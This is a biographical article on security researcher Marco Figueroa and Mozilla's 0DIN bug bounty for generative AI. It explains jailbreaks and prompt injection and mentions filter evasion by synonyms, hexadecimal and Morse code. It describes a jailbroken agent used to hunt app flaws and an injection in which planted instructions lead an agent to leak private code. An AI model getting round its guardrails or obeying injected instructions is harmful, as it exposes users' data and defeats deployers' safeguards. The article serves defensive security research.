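# Marco Figueroa: from threat research to Mozilla's 0DIN bug bounty for generative AI

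## What did Marco Figueroa do before working on AI security?

Marco Figueroa is an American security researcher at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser. Since July 2024 he has worked on 0DIN, Mozilla's program that pays outside researchers to find flaws in generative AI models. Before that, he spent most of two decades researching malicious software and the people who write it.

Some terms from that earlier work recur throughout his career. Threat research is the study of attackers, their tools and their campaigns, usually to help defenders detect them. It depends heavily on reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does without its source code. Criminals rarely publish their source code, so to learn what a piece of malware steals, an analyst has to run it on an isolated machine, watch it and read its machine instructions. A red team attacks a system with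 its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In a bug bounty, a company similarly invites outside researchers to look for security flaws and pays them for reporting what they find.

A guardrail is any safeguard meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful output. Developers train some guardrails into the model and place others around it as filters. In a podcast interview published by Pivot Point Security (2026), Figueroa said that certain words in a request, such as "exploit", trigger a refusal, and that a second filter checks the model's answer for the same words. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its guardrails should block. The simplest jailbreaks replace a word on the filter's list with a synonym that isn't on it. Prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions a developer gave to an AI application. A user can type it, or an attacker can hide it in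 a web page or an e-mail that the model will read.

### Consulting and conference talks, 2006 to 2010

The earliest job Figueroa has given a date for is in 2006, when he was a security analyst at a Fortune 50 company (one of the fifty largest American companies by revenue) that he did not name. He describes it in the opening of his chapter in *Tribe of Hackers Red Team*, a book of interviews with people who attack systems for a living. The opening appears on O'Reilly's *Marco Figueroa* page. A co-worker he calls Randy, an Oracle database developer, spent about a week asking him about particular network hacking techniques. Randy had co-founded a consulting company in India that had more than 100 employees, and attackers were hitting it every day. Figueroa counts this work for a colleague's business as his first red-team engagement.

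By 2008 Marco Figueroa was chief executive of his own firm, MAF Consulting in New York City. That summer he gave a talk with Kevin Figueroa and Anthony L. Williams, who also ran security firms, at two American hacker conferences, The Last HOPE on July 20 and DEF CON 16 on August 8. The talk, *VLANs Layer 2 Attacks* (Figueroa, Figueroa and Williams, 2008), covered a weakness in office networks that researchers had known about for years. A VLAN, or virtual local area network, splits one physical network into several that are supposed to stay separate, so that a visitor's laptop cannot reach the payroll server. The network switch enforces the split, but an attacker can sometimes get across by sending the switch misleading traffic. The speakers called it "alarming and disgusting at the same time" that networks were still open to such attacks, and proposed to revisit the attacks with current tools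 and offer fixes.

Two years later, Figueroa was giving talks on Nepenthes, an open-source honeypot, or decoy, that imitates software with known flaws. When malware attacks it, Nepenthes keeps a copy for analysts to take apart. He presented the tool in April to a New York user group, NYC*BUG (2010), in a talk that, according to the announcement, was to include a sample analysis of a malicious program. On July 16, he introduced it at The Next HOPE in *Detecting and Defending Your Network from Malware Using Nepenthes* (Figueroa, 2010).

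Other people share the name Marco Figueroa, but there is strong evidence that this speaker is the Mozilla researcher. The biography on RSA Conference's *Marco Figueroa* page, which dates from his time at the security company SentinelOne, repeats the 2010 HOPE biography nearly word for word and adds that he has spoken at DEF CON and HOPE. The contact address he gave the New York group in April 2010 uses the same domain as his 2008 consulting firm. The RSA Conference page lists no session, so it does not prove that he spoke there.

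### The NSA, McAfee and Intel

In the Pivot Point Security interview, Figueroa listed his later jobs in order: the NSA, McAfee, Intel, SentinelOne, BreachQuest and Mozilla. He left out the consulting firm and gave almost no dates. He said nothing about the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, except that he had worked there.

Figueroa's own word is the only source for his jobs at the NSA and McAfee. Neither employer appears in the biographies that SentinelOne, O'Reilly, the RSA Conference and the hacker conferences published. This is weak evidence against him, because speaker biographies are short and people who have done classified work often keep quiet about it. The timing of the NSA job is harder to explain. In July 2010 he was still presenting himself as a consultant. He also remembers being at McAfee when the man who now runs CrowdStrike was its chief technology officer. That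 man, George Kurtz, left McAfee in 2011, so a full-time NSA job between the consulting and McAfee would have lasted about a year at most. Figueroa may instead have worked at the NSA before 2006 (he says he has been in the industry for over 20 years), or he may have done the work as a contractor while consulting for others.

The interview is more reliable on the order of his jobs than on their timing. When the host asked whether he had overlapped with McAfee's founder, John McAfee, Figueroa said the founder "had just stepped away". John McAfee resigned from the company in 1994.

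At McAfee, an antivirus company, Figueroa hunted advanced persistent threats, or APTs. These are well-funded groups, usually backed by a government, that break into a network and stay there for months. Researchers track such a group by collecting malware and server addresses from many break-ins and looking for reused code or rented servers. Figueroa said he also helped "three letter agencies" with their investigations.

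He moved from McAfee to Intel, which owned McAfee at the time. There he did threat hunting on more than 800,000 machines, by his count. Threat hunters look for intruders that automatic alarms have missed. They guess how an intruder would behave, for instance by misusing a particular Windows tool, and then search every machine's records for signs of it.

He then spent two and a half years on an Intel team that looked for flaws in the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer before the operating system loads. Attackers value these flaws because code planted in the BIOS runs underneath the operating system, where antivirus software has trouble detecting it, and can survive a complete reinstallation. He later compared this work with ChatGPT when explaining his move to AI.

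SentinelOne's account of these years is shorter. According to *Marco Figueroa*, his author page at SentinelLabs, the company's research arm, he had spent "the last 7 years at Intel" as a senior security researcher. His first SentinelLabs study came out in October 2020, which suggests he started at Intel around 2013. Those seven years probably don't include his time at McAfee, which Intel owned, if he is right about Kurtz, who had left by 2013. More likely, he spent a couple of years at McAfee from about 2011 and then seven at Intel itself, which would make the two accounts agree. This also fits the show notes of Hacker Valley Studio, a podcast he appeared on while moving to SentinelOne, where he discussed the previous seven or eight years of his career, his niche in reverse-engineering malware and his part in the bug bounty community.

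### Publishing at SentinelOne

Figueroa told Pivot Point Security that much of his research before SentinelOne, especially at Intel, had been closed, and that at SentinelOne he could finally publish. SentinelLabs lists eight pieces under his name between October 22, 2020 and June 24, 2021. Three are guides for other analysts on building a malware lab, choosing tools and writing scripts for Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering program that the NSA released. The other five analyze real attacks. One covers the encryption and evasion techniques of the Ryuk ransomware. Another, from December 2020, compares a legitimate component of SolarWinds' network software with the backdoored copy known as SUPERNOVA and adds new signs for detecting it. In April 2021 he showed how to reverse-engineer the malicious documents that APT28, a group Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence, was using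 against targets in Kazakhstan.

The last two pieces show his method best. SentinelLabs' *Caught in the Cloud*, from May 2021, describes an intruder that SentinelOne's monitoring team caught inside a Docker container, a package that holds an application and everything it needs to run on any Linux server. The intruder ran a one-line command that fetched a short script from a public code-sharing site, which then fetched a longer script of 174 lines. The web addresses were encoded in base64, which turns readable text into a string of letters and digits, to hide them from casual readers and simple filters. Two lines of the longer script downloaded JPEG pictures.

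The picture's size, 6 megabytes, made Figueroa suspect that the intruder had hidden a Linux program inside it. He opened the file in an analysis tool and searched for the bytes that mark the start of such a program. The long script contained a command to skip the first 14,497 bytes of the picture and save the rest. Figueroa ran that command and loaded the result into Ghidra. It was XMRig 6.6.2, a program for mining the cryptocurrency Monero, built on December 17, 2020, a month before the scripts appeared in the wild.

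This was a petty crime, since a miner of this kind steals computing power and electricity. Figueroa took the intruder for a beginner because the script needlessly repeated an earlier command. Defenders learned no new exploit from the case, but they got a useful warning that many security products could not monitor activity inside containers, and that criminals who had noticed this needed only simple tricks.

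SentinelLabs' *Evasive Maneuvers*, published the following month, gave defenders more information they could use. It examined a wave of phishing e-mails that had been spreading IcedID since May. IcedID is malware that steals banking details and installs other malware, and many researchers expected it to replace Emotet, a criminal operation that police had broken up in early 2021. Figueroa analyzed nearly 500 files and other traces of the campaign.

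Each e-mail carried a Word document with instructions to click "Enable content", which allows macros, small programs stored inside Office files, to run. Security software inspects macros for malicious code, but this macro had none, so an analyst who examined only the macro would have missed the attack. The macro worked on the document's text, as legitimate macros do, but that text contained JavaScript that the attackers had written backwards and encoded in base64. The macro saved the JavaScript as a file that Windows treats as a small application, and a standard Windows component, mshta.exe, ran it. The script then downloaded a file from the attackers' server. The file had a .jpg ending but was really a Windows program library, which installed IcedID.

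The library was "packed", meaning its real code appeared only in memory once it ran. Figueroa loaded it into a debugger, which can pause a program at any chosen point, and set it to pause when the program requested new memory from Windows. He could then copy the unpacked code. He set a second pause for when the program opened a web connection, where he could see from the instructions on screen how it worked out the address of its control server.

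The research gave defenders a list of the attackers' domains, which criminals can replace in a day, and some longer-lasting signs of infection. An infected machine sends the control server a description of itself in a web cookie with recognizable field names, so a network team that sees those names in its traffic has found an infection. (The username in the sample cookie is "Marco", evidently from Figueroa's own test machine.) He also advised watching for unusual activity by mshta.exe. Both studies end by recommending the kind of product SentinelOne sells, but anyone can check traffic for those field names without buying it. Figueroa would again encounter the trick of encoding text so that a filter fails to recognize it. In the Pivot Point Security interview, he described using hexadecimal and Morse code to get past chatbot filters.

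### BreachQuest

His last SentinelLabs study came out in June 2021. By March 2022 he was head of product at BreachQuest, a Dallas incident response startup that had launched in August 2021. Incident response involves finding out how intruders broke in and what they took, shutting them out, and restoring the victim's systems.

His most visible work there was on Conti, a ransomware gang that encrypted victims' files, demanded money for the key, and threatened to publish what it had stolen. After the gang declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, someone leaked several years of its internal chats. Some reports described the leaker as a member of the gang, others as a Ukrainian researcher. BreachQuest spent a week on the material and published its analysis on March 9, as SiliconANGLE's *Leaked correspondence and files expose infamous Conti ransomware gang* (2022)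 reported the next day. The chats showed that the gang was run much like a company, with a recruiter, team leaders, salaried staff and a boss called Stern.

Figueroa explained the findings to the press. Threatpost, which had him on its podcast, reported that Conti had spent about $6 million on salaries, bonuses, tools and services over 13 months. Some employees did not know they were working for criminals. Turnover was high, so the gang had to keep training newcomers. Figueroa called its training materials the best he had ever seen and suggested that corporate security teams take the course. In E-Commerce Times' *BreachQuest Dissects, Publishes Pro-Russia Ransomware Group's Internal Chat Logs*, he warned companies against relying on backups, even in the cloud, because the gang looked for those first and stayed silent until the victim had no way out.

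He also told the E-Commerce Times that Conti "made $50 million in September". That would be more than a quarter of the estimated $180 million that SiliconANGLE reported the gang had extorted since it emerged in 2020.

BreachQuest was independent only briefly. Insurance Journal's *Resilience Acquires Texas-Based BreachQuest* (2024) reported its sale on February 21, 2024. The buyer, Resilience, sells cyber insurance and risk management. It wanted BreachQuest's software for cases of business e-mail compromise, a fraud in which criminals take over or imitate a company mailbox, often to redirect payments. The software connects to a client's cloud office accounts and lets investigators review past activity in them. Resilience quoted BreachQuest's chief executive, Shaun Gordon, in its announcement and did not name Figueroa.

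Figueroa may have left BreachQuest before it was sold. The company had shrunk from about 40 employees in February 2022 to about nine at the time of the sale, according to Coverager's *Resilience acquires BreachQuest*. In the Pivot Point Security interview, he mentioned the sale and then his move to Mozilla, without saying whether he had stayed until the sale. Even if he did, more than four months passed before he started at 0DIN in July 2024, and he did not say how he spent them.

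## What is 0DIN, and what does Figueroa do there?

0DIN, short for 0Day Investigative Network, is a bug bounty for generative AI that Mozilla announced on June 5, 2024. (A zero-day is a flaw that outsiders know about before the maker has had any time to fix it.) 0DIN covers widely used AI models, whichever company built them. It also sells tools for testing and protecting AI systems and a database of attacks, both based on what it learns from researchers' reports.

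### Why Mozilla started it

Mozilla used the history of bug bounties to make the case for the program in its announcement, *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility* (2024). According to the announcement, Netscape started the first bounty in the mid-1990s for bugs in its own browser. In 2002 the security company iDefense began paying for flaws in any vendor's software, and TippingPoint's Zero Day Initiative did the same from 2005. Both were middlemen between researchers and vendors. Later, HackerOne and Bugcrowd made it easy for a company to run its own bounty, so researchers could report to it directly.

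Mozilla argued that this arrangement left a gap in AI. Some AI companies had joined such platforms, but they paid for flaws in the supporting software, not in the models. Others had run temporary bounties for their models, which helped only those models. A system where each company pays for its own bugs is poorly suited to jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, so Mozilla brought back the middleman.

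The program has since partly returned to covering AI applications. Its current rules include attacks on them that start with a prompt injection and end in an unauthorized action, such as reading or changing someone's data.

### Figueroa's role

Figueroa almost certainly joined 0DIN after Mozilla had started it. The June announcement advertised three jobs, including one for a product or program manager, and both official titles he has held since fit that job. His July 2024 start date is an estimate based on his interview with Pivot Point Security around the end of October 2025, in which he said "we" had been running the program for over 15 months. The earliest dated record of him at Mozilla is Mozilla's *0Din* (2024), a short introduction for developers to the bounty, which he wrote in August 2024.

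His title has changed. In November 2024, the Cyber Security Today podcast episode *Mozilla's GenAI Bug Bounty And Education Program* introduced him as the "GenAI Bug Bounty Program Manager". The biography that Pivot Point Security published with its interview in April 2026 calls him Technical Product Manager. In the interview he called himself the "owner" of 0DIN, but since 0DIN belongs to Mozilla, he must have meant "owner" as software teams use it, for the person responsible for a product.

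The biography also credits him with overseeing the design and development of 0DIN's platform, writing code, hunting bugs himself and recruiting researchers. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so this one probably reflects how he or 0DIN sees the job.

Figueroa shares credit for 0DIN's products with several colleagues. Product Hunt, a website where companies launch new software, names Pedram Amini as the maker of 0DIN's attack database and its scanner, both of which he posted there in July 2025. Joe McBride presented the scanner on the same site in April 2026 and wrote the launch post for SusFactor, 0DIN's filter for malicious prompts. Amini, McBride, Figueroa and two others wrote the SusFactor paper, which 0DIN released in August 2026. The paper gives a Mozilla e-mail address for Figueroa, which is the latest evidence that he still works there.

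### From a report to a payment

At first, researchers sent their findings by e-mail. On October 17, 2024, Figueroa announced a web portal for submitting and tracking reports. Eleven days later, according to 0DIN's blog, he published a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the program's early public results.

Under 0DIN's terms, last updated on October 2, 2026, a researcher can first submit a short abstract that names the affected models and only outlines the flaw. Within three business days, 0DIN replies whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it might pay, and the researcher then decides whether to share the details. This partly protects researchers from giving away a valuable attack for nothing, although 0DIN sets the final amount at its discretion.

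Once 0DIN has the full report, it tries within two weeks to confirm that the attack works and assess how much harm it could do. The researcher must keep the finding confidential during that time. To qualify, the flaw must be new, unpublished and present in the latest generation of a commonly used model. Employees and contractors of Mozilla, or of the company whose model has the flaw, cannot take part.

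Reviewers also have to check for duplicates, which is harder than for ordinary software bugs because two people can describe the same jailbreak in different words. 0DIN trained a language model to measure how similar two jailbreaks are and uses it to help reviewers find matches.

When several researchers report the same flaw, the way 0DIN shares the money depends on the flaw's severity. If the severity is medium or higher, researchers who report it within seven days of the first report split the bounty. Two equally good reports of a flaw worth $2,500 would earn $1,250 each, but a better report earns something extra. For a low-severity flaw, the first researcher gets the full bounty, the second gets half and the third a fifth, so a $500 flaw could cost 0DIN $850 in total. Anyone who reports it later gets only a credit.

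The four tiers below combine the terms with 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, which advertises the rewards. The amounts are upper limits.

| Tier | Highest payment | Typical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $500 | Getting past a refusal or producing unsafe output with a single prompt, without stealing any data |
| Medium | $2,500 | Attacks that take several turns of conversation; breaking out of the restricted environment in which a model runs code |
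| High | $5,000 | Reliably planting harmful or misleading data in what a model reads or writes; the most serious jailbreaks |
| Severe | $15,000 | Extracting a closed model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that someone could copy it; the worst cases of running unauthorized commands through an AI application |

Extracting a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model, is a common kind of finding. It counts as medium in the advertisement, but prompt extraction starts at low in the terms.

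0DIN heavily advertises its $15,000 reward, but few researchers are likely to earn it. Jailbreaks, which the program is best known for, normally range from low to high severity, so even a very good one would earn $5,000.

After accepting a report, 0DIN signs a contract with the researcher and commits to send payment within 30 days. It requires government photo ID and tax forms, and it cannot pay people in countries under American sanctions. Researchers can stay anonymous in the published advisory, though not to 0DIN. They can also donate the money to one of 21 listed charities, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Tor Project.

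### Disclosure and the Threat Feed

0DIN tells the affected vendor about a flaw only after reaching an agreement with the researcher. The vendor first gets an overview and can ask for the full report. The next steps depend on where the flaw is.

A vendor has up to 120 days to fix a flaw in an application before 0DIN publishes it. If the vendor doesn't answer three contact attempts over two weeks, 0DIN publishes within 30 days. There is no deadline for a flaw in a model. 0DIN waits until it decides, "in our sole discretion", that the flaw no longer matters much for mainstream models. This keeps working jailbreaks out of public view, but it also removes the pressure a deadline puts on a slow vendor.

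Verified reports go into the Threat Feed, 0DIN's subscription database, whose customers include Cisco. According to 0DIN, each published entry names the affected models, classifies the technique, and includes sample prompts with the models' responses. Entries also include rules for detecting similar prompts and test results showing how reliably the attack works on each model. A free plan gives access to the dashboard and basic information about each report, but the prompts and responses require a paid plan.

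A collection of working attacks is also useful to attackers. When Amini launched the feed on Product Hunt, he recommended it to both defensive and offensive operators. In security, "offensive operators" often means red teams, but the paywall and account controls clearly provide some of the safety here.

The best public count of the program's output is on the sales page for 0DIN's *SusFactor*. As of September 22, 2026, the page listed 2,718 researchers and 874 verified submissions since October 2024, or a little under 40 submissions a month. That is about three researchers for every verified submission, so most researchers have probably never had one accepted. On Product Hunt in April 2026, McBride put the number of submissions in the thousands, which fits the later count only if he included rejected reports or counted individual prompts.

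### The scanner

0DIN used some of its reports to build the 0DIN Scanner, which other organizations can use to test their own systems. It sends a model or chatbot a series of attacks, called probes, and measures how many succeed. Users can schedule repeat scans, which helps because a new model version or a change to the instructions can reopen an old vulnerability. They can also compare their results with those of the leading commercial models.

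The tool builds on garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, and adds a graphical interface and reports. When 0DIN released the code in March 2026, it explained that staff make a new probe by reviewing a bounty report, classifying the technique and packaging the attack as a test that anyone can rerun. A separate open-source program scores the model's answers by how much prohibited content they contain.

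The free version of 0DIN's probe library has 179 community probes and six drawn exclusively from the bounty, according to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*. That is much less bounty material than suggested by 0DIN's claim, in its release post, that every probe in the library began as a researcher's finding. Customers of the paid edition get nearly 500 bounty probes for attacks that 0DIN has not yet made public.

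This gives 0DIN an awkward incentive to delay publication, because it can offer a flaw as an exclusive only while the flaw is unpublished. For flaws in models, 0DIN alone decides when to publish. There is no sign that it has delayed a disclosure for this reason. 0DIN's *Product Updates* also lists a free collection of its public disclosures, released on the data-sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026.

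### SusFactor

SusFactor extends the work from finding attacks to blocking them. It is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, with 560 million parameters (learned numbers). Before a prompt reaches the main AI model, SusFactor gives it a score from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks. The customer decides which scores let a prompt through, send it to a person for review, or block it.

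McBride announced SusFactor as an early-access beta on July 28, 2026, in *Mozilla protected your data; now we protect your LLM*. He wrote that customers wanted tools to ship AI systems safely, not a list of ways to break their models. SusFactor is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, so a company can use it without buying graphics chips or sending its users' prompts to anyone else.

Silverstein, Golub, Figueroa and two colleagues wrote *SusFactor*, the paper behind it. Figueroa is listed last, and they do not state who did which part of the work. They trained the classifier on 68,935 examples. About 50,000 were harmless, and half of those were prompts that resemble attacks, included so that the classifier would not flag prompts for alarming words alone. Of the 18,939 malicious examples, 3,426 came from the Threat Feed and nearly all the rest from one public dataset. Since the feed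 had fewer than a thousand verified reports, each must have supplied several examples on average. The team removed only exact copies, so many of the feed's examples are probably variations on the same attack.

They then tested it on attacks from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The test set had 338 attacks that had succeeded against some AI model and 100 harmless prompts. SusFactor missed 12.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 9.0% of the harmless prompts. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, was 0.954. A perfect AUROC is 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

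That was narrowly the highest AUROC among the classifiers they compared. Prompt Guard 2, a free classifier from Meta, scored 0.946. The two confidence intervals overlap (0.933 to 0.972 for SusFactor, 0.922 to 0.965 for Prompt Guard 2), so 0DIN does not claim a significant win in its summary of the paper. At its default setting, Prompt Guard 2 misses almost twice as many attacks as SusFactor but flags fewer than half as many harmless prompts. WildGuard, a much larger model, missed only 1.2% of attacks but flagged 45 of the 100 harmless prompts, which would make it very annoying to use.

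To measure the effect of the bounty data, the team trained a second version without the 3,426 Threat Feed examples and changed nothing else. About 41 of the 338 attacks got through the version trained with the feed data, compared with 262 for the version trained without it. The feed made up only 5% of all training examples and 18% of the malicious ones.

This is good evidence that the feed data helped SusFactor, though the size of the effect is less certain. The second version gave nearly everything a low score and flagged only one of the 100 harmless prompts. Lowering its threshold would have caught more attacks but also caused more false alarms. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell from 0.954 to 0.733, a large but less dramatic drop. The comparison also uses only one training run of each version.

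Silverstein and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that real attackers provide something synthetic data does not, but the test supports this less well. All the attacks in the test came from automated methods in published research. The largest losses by far were in the three groups with conspicuous machine-made gibberish, where the second version missed 85% to 96% of attacks without the feed. In the group written in fluent English, the share missed rose from 11.6% to 31.9%. The feed includes gibberish attacks, and the public training data evidently had too few. A few thousand machine-made examples might have closed much of the gap, but the paper reports no such experiment.

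SusFactor did less well on WildGuardTest, a second benchmark with 1,699 prompts. Its AUROC was 0.878, third behind Mistral's moderation service (0.906) and WildGuard (0.898). It missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts. It correctly classified about 99% of the plainly harmless prompts, but flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless ones that look like attacks.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in daily use than these percentages suggest, because most real prompts are harmless. Suppose a company receives 10,000 prompts and 100 of them are attacks. At the JailbreakBench rates, SusFactor would catch 88 attacks and also flag 891 harmless prompts. About nine out of ten alerts would be false, as 0DIN acknowledges. It recommends that each customer adjust the threshold, automatically block only the highest scores and send the middle range to human reviewers. A higher threshold lets more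 attacks through.

SusFactor was also not built to catch malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document that the AI system reads later, because it examines only the prompt. 0DIN says covering these attacks is its top development priority. The classifier reads at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, and its makers have trained and tested it only in English.

Everyone who wrote the paper works for the company that sells SusFactor. Outsiders cannot repeat the training because the Threat Feed is proprietary, but the team plans to release its evaluation code so that others can check the benchmark scores.

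## What does Figueroa say about AI security, and does it hold up?

Figueroa set out his views on AI security most fully in an hour-long conversation with John Verry, host of Pivot Point Security's Virtual CISO Podcast. The episode page is dated April 2, 2026, but they recorded the conversation five months earlier. Figueroa said OpenAI had released a security tool called Aardvark "yesterday", and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils Aardvark, an autonomous GPT-5 agent built to hunt software vulnerabilities* (2025) reported the launch on October 30, 2025, so his claims date from October 31.

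He had been speaking about AI for about a year by then. Jim Love interviewed him about jailbreaks and prompt injection for the November 9, 2024 weekend edition of Cyber Security Today. HackMiami, a Florida security group, lists him as the keynote speaker of its 2025 conference. Black Hills Information Security's *HackMiami XII* gives May 17 as the date of the talks. He said he also appeared on Hacker Valley Studio about once a month to predict what AI companies would do next. He told Verry he had correctly predicted OpenAI's web browser, but also said "a little birdie" had told him about it. His latest known conference talk was at Ekoparty in Buenos Aires, held from October 22 to 24, 2025. Ekoparty's *Call for Speakers* (2025) advertised more than 10,000 hackers.

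### Testing a model as social engineering

Figueroa called AI testing "almost like social engineering on a technical level". Social engineering means tricking people, for instance by phoning an employee and pretending to be from IT. A traditional tester reads a program's code or sends it malformed data, while someone testing a chatbot mostly types ordinary sentences and reads the replies. Figueroa said that developers train their models to be helpful and that a persuasive request exploits this. Verry added that models learn from human writing, so tricks that work on people might work on them too.

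Figueroa's evidence was 0DIN's first bounty reports. He said the team had expected to need people with doctorates and experienced hackers, but the first submissions came from musicians, teachers and artists. He gave no numbers. Less than a year later, 0DIN described its contributors differently. In the SusFactor paper, Silverstein, Figueroa and colleagues attribute the attacks to "security researchers with domain expertise in LLM exploitation". Both descriptions may be true, if amateurs came first and professionals followed. Each also suits its audience, since the first encourages newcomers to join the bounty and the second makes the data sound more valuable to customers.

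Persuasion is only one kind of attack. The SusFactor tests included machine-generated gibberish that wouldn't persuade anyone, and even the fluent, persuasive requests came from an automated method rather than a musician.

Figueroa imagined a bank whose chatbot tells customers their last five charges, and an attacker who gets it to reveal someone else's. He compared this to an old web flaw, the insecure direct object reference, in which a site returns any record a visitor requests without checking whether the visitor may see it. The comparison is good, but it also weakens his point about social engineering. If the bank's database checks who is logged in before it returns any charges, the chatbot never receives another customer's data, so an attacker can't persuade it to reveal any.

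He also said that testing a model takes "an army", because a single company has only one way of thinking about attacks. This is a reasonable argument for a bounty like the one 0DIN runs.

### Adopting AI faster than securing it

Figueroa thinks companies add AI to their products out of fear of missing out, often using AI-written code that nobody properly reviewed. His main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI models to tools and data.

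Before MCP, a developer who wanted a model to use a calendar, a database and a code repository had to write a separate connection for each, and other developers had to repeat the work for their own AI applications. With MCP, the owner of a tool provides one small program, an MCP server, which gives any compatible application a list of the tool's actions and the inputs each one needs. When the model picks an action, the application sends the request to the server and passes the result back to the model.

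Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Figueroa remembers thinking "this can't be" when he read about it, and it reminded him of 2006. MCP had no authentication (checking who is connecting) and no authorization (checking what they are allowed to do). Data could travel unencrypted, and a malicious server could attack the application, or a malicious application could attack the server.

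He was right about the main point. The first specification openly left out both checks and let developers arrange their own. A revision dated March 26, 2025 added an authorization scheme for servers reached over the web. It uses OAuth, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. The user logs in with the service, which gives the application a token, a temporary key that can be limited to certain actions. A second revision in June made it harder for a malicious server to obtain a token meant for another service, but authorization remained optional in both revisions.

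The criticism is less fair to how many people first used MCP. Their servers ran on their own computers and exchanged messages directly with the application, so there was no network traffic to encrypt. Figueroa also guessed that Anthropic had "vibe coded" the protocol, meaning that the company let an AI write it with little review. He offered no evidence and said he had forgotten to ask a friend who is high up at Anthropic.

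He made the same guess about flaws in GitHub's and Asana's MCP servers. The GitHub problem, at least, had another cause. The security company Invariant Labs showed in May 2025 that instructions planted in a public project could lead a user's AI agent to leak that user's private code. Neither better server code nor a login would have fixed this, because the agent already had permission to read both projects. The attack relied on the agent having sensitive data, untrusted input and a way to send data out, which MCP makes easy to combine. An Anthropic speaker called this combination the "lethal trifecta" at the San Francisco conference BSidesSF in March 2026, according to an attendee's *Notes from BSidesSF 2026* (2026).

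Later flaws fit Figueroa's general complaint. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reported ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, a popular program for running AI models on one's own computer. They included memory-safety errors, a type of bug programmers have known about for decades. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, from July 2026, disclosed an unfixed flaw in the AI coding tool Cursor. Mindgard said nobody seemed interested in fixing it.

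Examples like these can't show that AI products are less secure than other new software, because popular products attract more people looking for flaws. Many of the people making the argument also sell AI security services. Mindgard, for example, sells security testing. Mozilla wrote in March 2026 that many companies were deploying AI without clearly understanding where they were vulnerable, and in the same post offered them free assessments by 0DIN.

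### Finding software flaws in minutes

Figueroa went "all in with AI" within a month of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, after he gave it a thousand lines of code and asked it to find the vulnerability. Within a minute, he said, it had found the flaw and named the software package the code came from. At Intel, he had needed two years to understand the firmware flaws he was hunting.

He probably read too much into this. If a model can name the package, the code was likely in its training data, and a description of the flaw may have been there too. The length is also doubtful, because the first ChatGPT could handle only about 3,000 words at a time, and a thousand lines of code would usually exceed that. He may have pasted the code in pieces. But he was right about where the technology was going.

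At Ekoparty he asked an audience of about 200 to name an app, and they chose Discord, a chat program. He ran an AI agent on the Mac version, using a jailbreak to prevent refusals and a prompt of about 200 lines that drew on his reverse-engineering experience. By the time he finished talking, the agent had listed 60 vulnerabilities. He told the audience that even if half were false, 30 would be left.

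He did not measure that half, and he did not say that anyone had checked the 60. By his own account, the list takes ten minutes and is only the start of the work. He then picks the candidates that might pay the most, has the AI write and test code that exploits one, and confirms the result by hand. The demonstration was less spontaneous than it sounds, because Figueroa had examined Discord before and knew the framework it used. That is how he could tell the audience on the spot what kinds of memory errors it had.

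A better-documented case came nine months later. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how three researchers at the security company Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees on July 25, 2026. Through one of those accounts they could reach OpenAI's internal code, and they submitted a harmless proposed change to prove it.

They had started two days earlier with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software called Discourse. They noticed that Discourse handled one image format in an unusual way, passing it to a library called libheif, and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the installed copy. Claude found that the copy lacked some security fixes. This let the team run their own code on the forum, and a separate mistake in OpenAI's login system let them go from there to ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI fixed its part about 14 hours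 after the first report and paid $6,500.

This is good evidence that AI makes skilled researchers faster. They got from the initial discovery to OpenAI's code in less than 72 hours. But it was people who suspected that the forum could lead to employee accounts and narrowed the search to one library. The libheif developers had also changed the vulnerable code the year before, so the model had to spot a missing fix, which is usually easier than discovering an unknown flaw.

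Others in the industry had come to agree with Figueroa by then. OpenAI had built Aardvark into its coding product and renamed it Codex Security, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argued that the internet had stayed secure partly because finding flaws was as hard as writing software, which was no longer true, as AI Council's *The End of the Internet As We Know It* (2026) summarizes. Constantin's *In one week, AI proved it can break in and lock down* (2026) described AI finding flaws for defenders to fix and breaking into systems only days apart. The speaker in Pass the SALT's *Invited talk* (2026), on Firefox security, was more cautious, saying that language models can speed up some of the work but people have to review the results.

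Companies that receive AI-written reports have a different problem. According to *Notes from BSidesSF 2026*, Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, spoke at the conference about bounty programs being overwhelmed by AI-generated "slop". The notes cite curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which shut down its bounty.

Figueroa and Moussouris can both be right, because AI has made plausible reports much easier to write than to check. If someone sent Discord 60 unchecked candidates, its staff would have to investigate every one, and at Figueroa's hypothetical rate they would waste half that effort. Hacktron did the checking itself and could demonstrate the break-in. Figueroa checks his findings too, but he talked about the money a finder could earn and not about the work the reports create for whoever reads them.

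This claim doesn't obviously help 0DIN, because a program that pays for reports is exposed to the same flood. However, 0DIN mostly buys attacks on models, and Figueroa was talking about flaws in ordinary software.

### Matching attacks by meaning

Antivirus companies have long relied on signatures, which are patterns that identify known malware. Analysts often write them with YARA, a tool that flags files containing the pieces of text or code they list. Figueroa said he spent three months trying a variant of YARA on prompts and that it "does not work", because people word the same attack differently.

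0DIN needed signatures because a Fortune 50 customer wanted to know when someone was trying to jailbreak its models, and because 0DIN didn't want to pay for the same jailbreak twice. Figueroa said his team had solved the problem by combining embeddings with locality-sensitive hashing (LSH).

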